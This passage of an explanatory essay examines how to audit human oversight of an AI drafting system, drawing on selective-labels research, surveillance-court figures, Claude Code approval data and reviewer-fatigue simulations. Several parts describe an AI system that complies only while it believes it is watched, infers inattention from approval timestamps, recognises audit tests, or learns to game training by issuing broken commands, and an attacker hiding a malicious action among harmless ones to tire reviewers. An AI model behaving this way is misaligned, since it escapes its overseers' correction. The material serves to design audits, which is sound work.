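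Statisticians call this a problem of selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of an employer that sees how well people do the job only if it hires them. Here the system's decision to submit a draft determines whether anyone sees the director's verdict.

A standard correction for missing cases gives more weight to the observed cases that most resemble them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that such corrections often fail even if the data include every relevant factor. If the system never submits a certain kind of clause, there are no verdicts on it to weight.

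*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decisions by people such as judges, who may know things that aren't in the data. AI filters avoid this difficulty because their developers can record everything a filter used to choose drafts. They lose this advantage if an employee also picks which drafts to send to the director.

Refitting the forecast can make a small mistake much larger. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example that also works in the restaurant. Suppose the chef's notebook contains 90 per cent fish dishes and 10 per cent meat dishes, and the owner would approve all of them. The chef uses a crude forecasting program with a single dial. Turning the dial up from zero raises the forecast for meat and lowers it for fish.

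Most of the dishes are fish, so if the program had verdicts on all of them, it would set the dial to zero and the chef would propose everything. But suppose the dial starts slightly above zero and the chef proposes only the dishes it favours. The owner sees only meat and approves it all, so the next refit turns the dial up to its maximum. The chef never proposes fish again, and the veto rate is zero throughout.

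Computer scientists study a similar problem called "apple tasting". A learner finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it, and it makes a mistake by eating a bad apple or leaving a good one. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, study how this one-sided feedback affects the number of mistakes. Suppose one of the rules the learner is considering is exactly right. If it found out whether every apple was good, its mistakes would either stop at some fixed number or keep growing in proportion to the number of apples. When it finds out only about the apples it eats, its mistakes can also grow with the square root of the number of apples.

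In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose which apple to consider next, as a proposer can with its drafts. For some problems, mistakes still grow at roughly the square-root rate. To see why, suppose the learner has 10,000 drafts, 100 each of 100 kinds. The director may dislike them all or like just one kind, and her verdict on one kind gives no clue about the others. Trying every kind once would lead to 99 or 100 vetoes, but skipping a kind risks withholding 100 drafts that she would have approved. Mistakes grow more slowly, or stop, if the learner can infer enough about the remaining drafts from her verdicts on others.

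### Paying for more rejections

The most direct remedy is to submit some drafts that the forecast would discard. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) adapts an algorithm for apple tasting that tastes a random selection of the apples the learner would have left.

Suppose the filter discards 1,000 drafts a year and the legal director agrees to read 50 of them, chosen at random. If she would have approved 10 per cent of the discarded drafts, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of those. If she would have approved only 1 per cent, the chance is about 40 per cent. At five minutes a draft, reading the sample would take her just over four hours. Borderline drafts would reveal more about where her limit lies, but random ones are better for finding mistakes that nobody would suspect from the forecast.

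Overman and Bayati's experiment gives some idea of how much exploration can reduce rewards. Their models acted at random 10 per cent of the time during training. The average reward was 3.5 in training and 8.4 in tests without random actions, a gap that Overman and Bayati attribute to the exploration. Some of the random actions were dangerous. A draft that needs approval is safer, because it can do harm only if the director approves it by mistake. But a principal who reveals her exact limits may get worse terms from a proposer whose aims differ from hers.

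Having a language model judge the discarded drafts in her place might be cheaper, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gives a reason for caution. In one test, open models received offers of between 10 and 50 points and could refuse any offer and take 40 points instead. Only one of the twelve models put its limit where the payoffs required. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three had no clear limit. Bin Tareaf could tell these cases apart because every model faced the same offers. The overall rejection rate wouldn't have distinguished them. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so stronger ones may do better, but developers should first compare any stand-in's verdicts with the real principal's.

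Another remedy is to keep each discarded draft with its forecast. If the director's wishes change, the developers can then look for old drafts that she might now want. A record of votes alone can leave out a lot. In all 60 main games in Fuad Ali's study, the representative whose group stood to lose had asked for a plan that would have benefited everyone, but the votes alone would make that representative look like an obstacle to agreement.

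Discarded drafts can also improve the forecast before anybody judges them. Valdrighi and colleagues give each unjudged case a range for its chance of success, say 20 to 60 per cent, and train the forecast against the worst case in that range. They prove that this limits the error, and that the limit is tighter when the ranges are narrower or fewer cases are unjudged. In simulated lending decisions, their method did nearly as well as training with every outcome known. But if the developers know nothing about a draft, its range is 0 to 100 per cent, and the guarantee is weak.

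Storage is cheap, but reading the drafts takes time, and some may contain confidential or dangerous material. Developers also have to be careful about what they leave out of training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a software tool with an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded failures carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and treating them as bad.

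Developers can save the drafts that a separate filter rejects, but if the model learns not to write such drafts, there are none to save. Cursor Tab's developers changed the model instead of filtering its suggestions. To see what such a model no longer proposes, developers could run an older version on the same requests and compare the results, though this would take extra computing.

Principals can also give more than a yes or no. If the director ranks four drafts, she compares six pairs, or ten if she includes the existing contract in the ranking. She would veto any draft she ranks below the contract. Without the contract, the ranking would only show which draft she likes best, and she might hate them all. But she has to read four drafts instead of one.

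Reasons help the system generalise from a veto, and even a plain statement can help. Chen and colleagues found that a sentence saying which edits had already failed or were already in use reduced repeat proposals by 16 percentage points, compared with a neutral list of the same edits. *Search Engines Never Say No* found a smaller effect from explaining a refusal. The two agents that generally heeded refusals declined to answer 83.7 per cent of the time when the tool gave an explanation and 79.5 per cent when it didn't. They declined 92.5 per cent of the time after a direct instruction and 29.2 per cent after a mild warning.

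Writing reasons takes time, and people don't always know or state their real ones. The system may also read too much into what a principal writes. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" led models to change between 4 and 11 per cent of their answers. If the director asks an innocent question about a clause, the system may withdraw it and treat her question as a veto. Developers should record questions separately from vetoes and have the system ask for her verdict before it drops the clause.

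## How can strong control be told from a principal who has stopped looking?

If the legal director approves every clause that the AI system drafts, her approvals alone don't show whether the system has learned exactly what she will accept or she is signing without reading.

Political scientists faced the same difficulty with government agencies, which write most rules themselves while elected officials seldom step in. Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast (1989), in *A Theory of Political Control and Agency Discretion*, modelled policy-making as a game that begins when elected officials delegate authority to an agency. In the simplest version, only the bureaucrats actively make policy, but their choice depends entirely on what the elected officials want. Calvert and colleagues distinguished an agency's authority from its discretion. The chef who writes a restaurant's menus has authority, but he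 has no discretion if the owner's tastes determine what he writes.

A principal can also exercise control when she delegates. An owner who chose her chef carefully and told him what she liked might get suitable menus for years without reading one. So a principal who has stopped looking hasn't necessarily lost control, but she depends on something other than her own checking to keep the proposals close to her wishes.

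### Compliance that rests on a mistake

Sometimes that something else is the proposer's false belief that the principal still looks. In the earlier example, the owner is at 0.4 and last week's menu is at 0. The chef wants 1 but offers 0.8 every week, the most she will accept. In March she stops reading, but he doesn't know, so the threat of a veto still keeps him at 0.8.

He can't learn whether she reads the menus from her signature on one at 0.8, because she would sign it whether or not she had read it. He is more likely to find out through an accident, such as a glaring misprint that prices soup at £900. Suppose he starts out 90 per cent sure that she reads the menus, and an owner who reads them would notice such a misprint four times in five. Each misprint she signs multiplies the odds that she is reading by 0.2.

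| Misprints signed | Chef's estimate of the chance that she reads | His next menu |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 7% | 1 |

Offering 0.8 leaves him 0.2 from his favourite for certain. Offering 1 leaves him a full unit away if she reads it and vetoes it, so he takes the risk once he thinks the chance that she reads is below 20 per cent. The menus stay the same until the third misprint, and she never vetoes one. An AI system that can see timestamps might not need misprints, since an approval two seconds after a forty-page contract arrives is enough evidence that nobody read it.

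### What 500 approvals are worth

An auditor can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a clean record reveals. The rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the director has approved 500 clauses and vetoed none. If she is attentive and the system is good, she would veto perhaps 0.2 per cent of its clauses, so the chance of no vetoes is

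0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Suppose a director has vetoed none of a system's 500 clauses. If she is attentive and would veto 0.2 per cent of clauses, the chance of this clean record is about 0.37. If she is disengaged, the chance is 1. An auditor who began with even odds should now put the chance that she is attentive at 27 per cent. That is weak evidence from 500 decisions, and it gets weaker as the system improves. If an attentive director would veto only 0.02 per cent of clauses, the chance of a clean record is about 0.9, and the odds hardly move. A single veto would prove that she had looked at least once, but at a rate of 0.2 per cent the auditor would wait an average of 500 clauses for it.

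New instructions provide a better test. Suppose the director announces that she wants shorter payment deadlines. If she is in control, the clauses will shift with a probability of 0.8. If she isn't, they might still shift with a probability of 0.1, perhaps because customers started asking for the same thing. When they do shift, the odds rise eightfold:

0.37 × 8 ≈ 3

The auditor now puts the odds at about 3 to 1 in favour of control. If the clauses had stayed the same, the odds would have been about 12 to 1 against it.

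This calculation wrongly equates being attentive with being in control. A system that follows instructions would shorten the deadlines even if the director never opened another draft. The probability of a shift would then be about 0.8 whether or not she was reading, and the odds that she is attentive would stay at 0.37 to 1. The second test therefore measures how responsive the system is. Studies of what happens when a new principal takes over have the same limitation. Many vetoes occur only when the director is attentive and the system is unresponsive. A low veto count fits the other three combinations, including the one in which the system ignores her and she doesn't notice.

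The auditor can test the director's attention by planting a few clauses that she would certainly refuse, and withdrawing any that she approves. Suppose an attentive director catches 80 per cent of them. She would miss three in a row with probability 0.2³, or 0.008, so three misses cut the odds that she is attentive by a factor of 125, whereas the 500 ordinary approvals cut them by a factor of 2.7. The planted clauses have to be about as hard to spot as real faults, because a director who catches an absurd clause may still miss a badly worded indemnity.

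### Before the final application

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may carry out surveillance for intelligence purposes. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explained in letters to Congress that the approval rate newspapers usually quote, over 99 per cent, counts only final applications. On its own, that rate makes the court look like a principal who has stopped reading.

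The government normally submits a draft at least a week before it wants a decision. One of the court's lawyers checks the draft, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that lists any weaknesses. The staff tell the government which way the judge is leaning. The government can then add facts, change the request, ask for a hearing, submit the application as it stands, or drop it. Both sides usually know the outcome by the time a final application arrives.

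Between July and September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters. Walton warned that it can be a judgment call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone caused it, since most of the exchanges were informal. He was also answering criticism of his own court. But somebody has to read a draft to ask questions about it, so the 24.4 per cent figure is much better evidence of attention than the approval rate.

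The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts now includes the drafts in its published annual figures. If the government drops a draft after learning that the judge won't approve it, the office counts that as a denial. A modification might shorten the surveillance, redefine its target, add a reporting requirement or tighten the rules for handling what the government collects.

The Department of Justice (2026) reported the 2025 figures counted both from final applications and from drafts. Of 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, the court modified 8, and the government withdrew none. The draft-based count, which also includes physical searches, covers 257 applications. The court granted 157 of these as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. It therefore changed or refused about 3 per cent by the final-application count and 39 per cent by the draft-based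 count. The draft-based figure for the same kinds of application in 2024 was about 26 per cent. As with a veto rate, the rise could mean stricter judges or weaker drafts.

Even the fuller count excludes changes that the government made to its supporting facts, and nobody counts the requests that government lawyers never drafted because they expected the judges to refuse them. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts does report cases in which the court said it had considered appointing an outside adviser on a new legal question, and the government then dropped or altered the application so that the question no longer arose. There were no such cases in 2024.

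A company could keep similar records by saving each clause's first draft, the director's questions and the final version. Changes that follow one of her questions are evidence that she is reading and that the system responds, while changes the system makes unprompted are evidence only about the system.

### How closely people watch AI agents

Coding agents request approval an enormous number of times. The coding agent Claude Code long asked its users by default before it ran commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97 per cent. An attentive user might well accept as many, because most commands are harmless.

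Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent put to them, which suggests that they do push back on some decisions, though some presumably just preferred another approach. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Studying the plan and then approving the commands without close review is reasonable only if the agent keeps to the plan, because otherwise the user has not reviewed what the agent actually does.

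Anthropic then ran an experiment with planted faults. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

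These testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, and the company published the result to support making the automated reviewer the default. Some of the decline may also have occurred because hurried testers were more likely to reach 50 requests. But even with generous allowances for these problems, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent is very low, and nobody could have worked it out from the 97 per cent.

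If people do tire, asking them to review more can make them less effective. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the reviewer was sent the riskiest-looking 64 per cent of 125 possible agent actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous actions got through. When the reviewer was sent all 125, 57 per cent got through. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it, so the results illustrate the problem but don't show how large it is in practice.

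The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit tiredness by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. The harmless actions would also lower the veto rate.

Many users have stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Users can't refuse requests they never receive, so an auditor shouldn't count the actions in those sessions as approvals.

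But a user who doesn't approve each step may still be watching. In earlier usage data reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong, which a count of refused requests alone would not show.

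Automated review leaves even more out of the human's record. Cursor reports that its reviewer blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it checks and explains each block to the agent, which can often find a narrower or safer way to proceed. Only about 7 per cent of chats with this reviewer interrupt the user at all. The blocked actions, like the surveillance court's drafts, hold most of the useful evidence, and a company loses that evidence if it saves only what reached a person.

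### Long reviews and good questions

Time spent and questions asked are better signs of attention than approvals, but people can work hard at a review and still miss what matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. Participants had to run a set of automatic checks, which they knew covered only the basics. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that these checks did not catch.

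Participants left 43 of 71 such faults in place. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Yet in 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the compulsory checks.

Participants often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should come to zero, but running the supplied example again would not. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the fault in only 35 of the 71 cases, and in five of those they didn't realise what it showed.

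People who fixed the fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who didn't spent 5.8. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so a long review may be a result of finding a fault as well as a cause. Those who fixed it also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62 per cent against 43 per cent, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An auditor who judged diligence by keystrokes might therefore favour the wrong people. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably separate the two groups.

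For the legal director, the content of her questions therefore matters more than their number. Somebody who hasn't read a clause could ask "Is this clause all right?" but probably couldn't ask "Who pays if the supplier goes bankrupt before delivery?"

A proposer that seldom fails visibly may also make its reviewers less careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task immediately before had an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. Feedback may keep reviewers careful for longer than an obvious failure does. The share of hidden faults that participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent after they saw how their first three solutions had done, although practice could explain part of the rise.

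The tasks were short, and one participant said they felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. The share of faults people caught ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest. The study is good evidence that confident, active reviewers can miss a great deal, but not good evidence of how much a professional reviewer misses in ordinary work.

A principal may also read carefully but be unable to act on what she finds. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitoring a system from intervening in it, and warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. If the company sends each contract to the customer before the director finishes reading it, her review times may look excellent even though she controls nothing. Conversely, she might ignore individual clauses but every quarter study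 the disputes they cause and have the developers retrain the system. Gaube and colleagues would count that as oversight, which they judge by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

### Running the same proposer again

The most direct measure of a principal's influence is the gap between what the proposer submits and what it would choose without review. Researchers can rarely observe this gap for a chef or an agency, but they can give an AI model the same task several times and change only what it believes about the principal.

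Suppose the director wants to limit what her company must pay a customer if something goes wrong. The system drafts the clause, and it may favour a high limit because customers sign faster. An auditor takes 100 old requests and runs each under three sets of instructions. The average limits for three imaginary systems might look like this:

| What the system is told | First system | Second system | Third system |
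|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts up to £1 million and reviews every draft | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| She accepts up to £2 million and reviews every draft | £2m | £1m | £2m |
| She accepts up to £1 million but nobody reviews the drafts | £1m | £1m | £3m |

In normal use, under the first set of instructions, she would not veto anything these systems do. The first follows her stated wishes whether or not anyone checks. The second ignores them, but its usual limit happens to suit her. The third complies because it expects a review, so her control over it will last only as long as it expects one.

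As with the more adventurous owner, raising her limit is more informative than lowering it, because it can show that the system had been holding back.

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the auditor needs enough runs to tell a real gap from chance. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts exceed her limit when the system expects a review, and 35 of 100 do when it doesn't. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in fifty. With only 20 drafts in each group, the same rates would mean 4 and 7 drafts over the limit, and chance could easily produce that gap.

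A more serious limit is that a model may recognise the test. If the third system suspects that the message about absent reviewers is a trick, it will keep to £1 million and look just like the first. Finding no gap is therefore only weak evidence that the system doesn't depend on being watched, though a large gap is good evidence that it does. A system could also become more cautious when it thinks nobody will catch its mistakes, which would reverse the gap.

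The auditor could avoid the pretence by actually leaving some drafts unreviewed until later, chosen at random from work that the company can easily undo. Random choice matters because people don't switch off review at random. When Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety checks had flagged, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer. Users had mostly chosen their kind of review, so their tasks may have differed as well.

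Changing the instructions also leaves the model's training unchanged. If developers trained the second system on a thousand of the director's vetoes, those vetoes may be why it drafts £1 million limits, even though its drafts don't change with what the auditor tells it about her wishes. To find out, the developers would have to train a copy without those vetoes and compare the two systems' drafts, which could be expensive.

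None of these reruns involves the director, so the auditor still needs the planted clauses to find out whether she is reading. If the company has the third system and she misses three planted clauses in a row, the system is keeping its limits at £1 million only because it predicts that she is reading.
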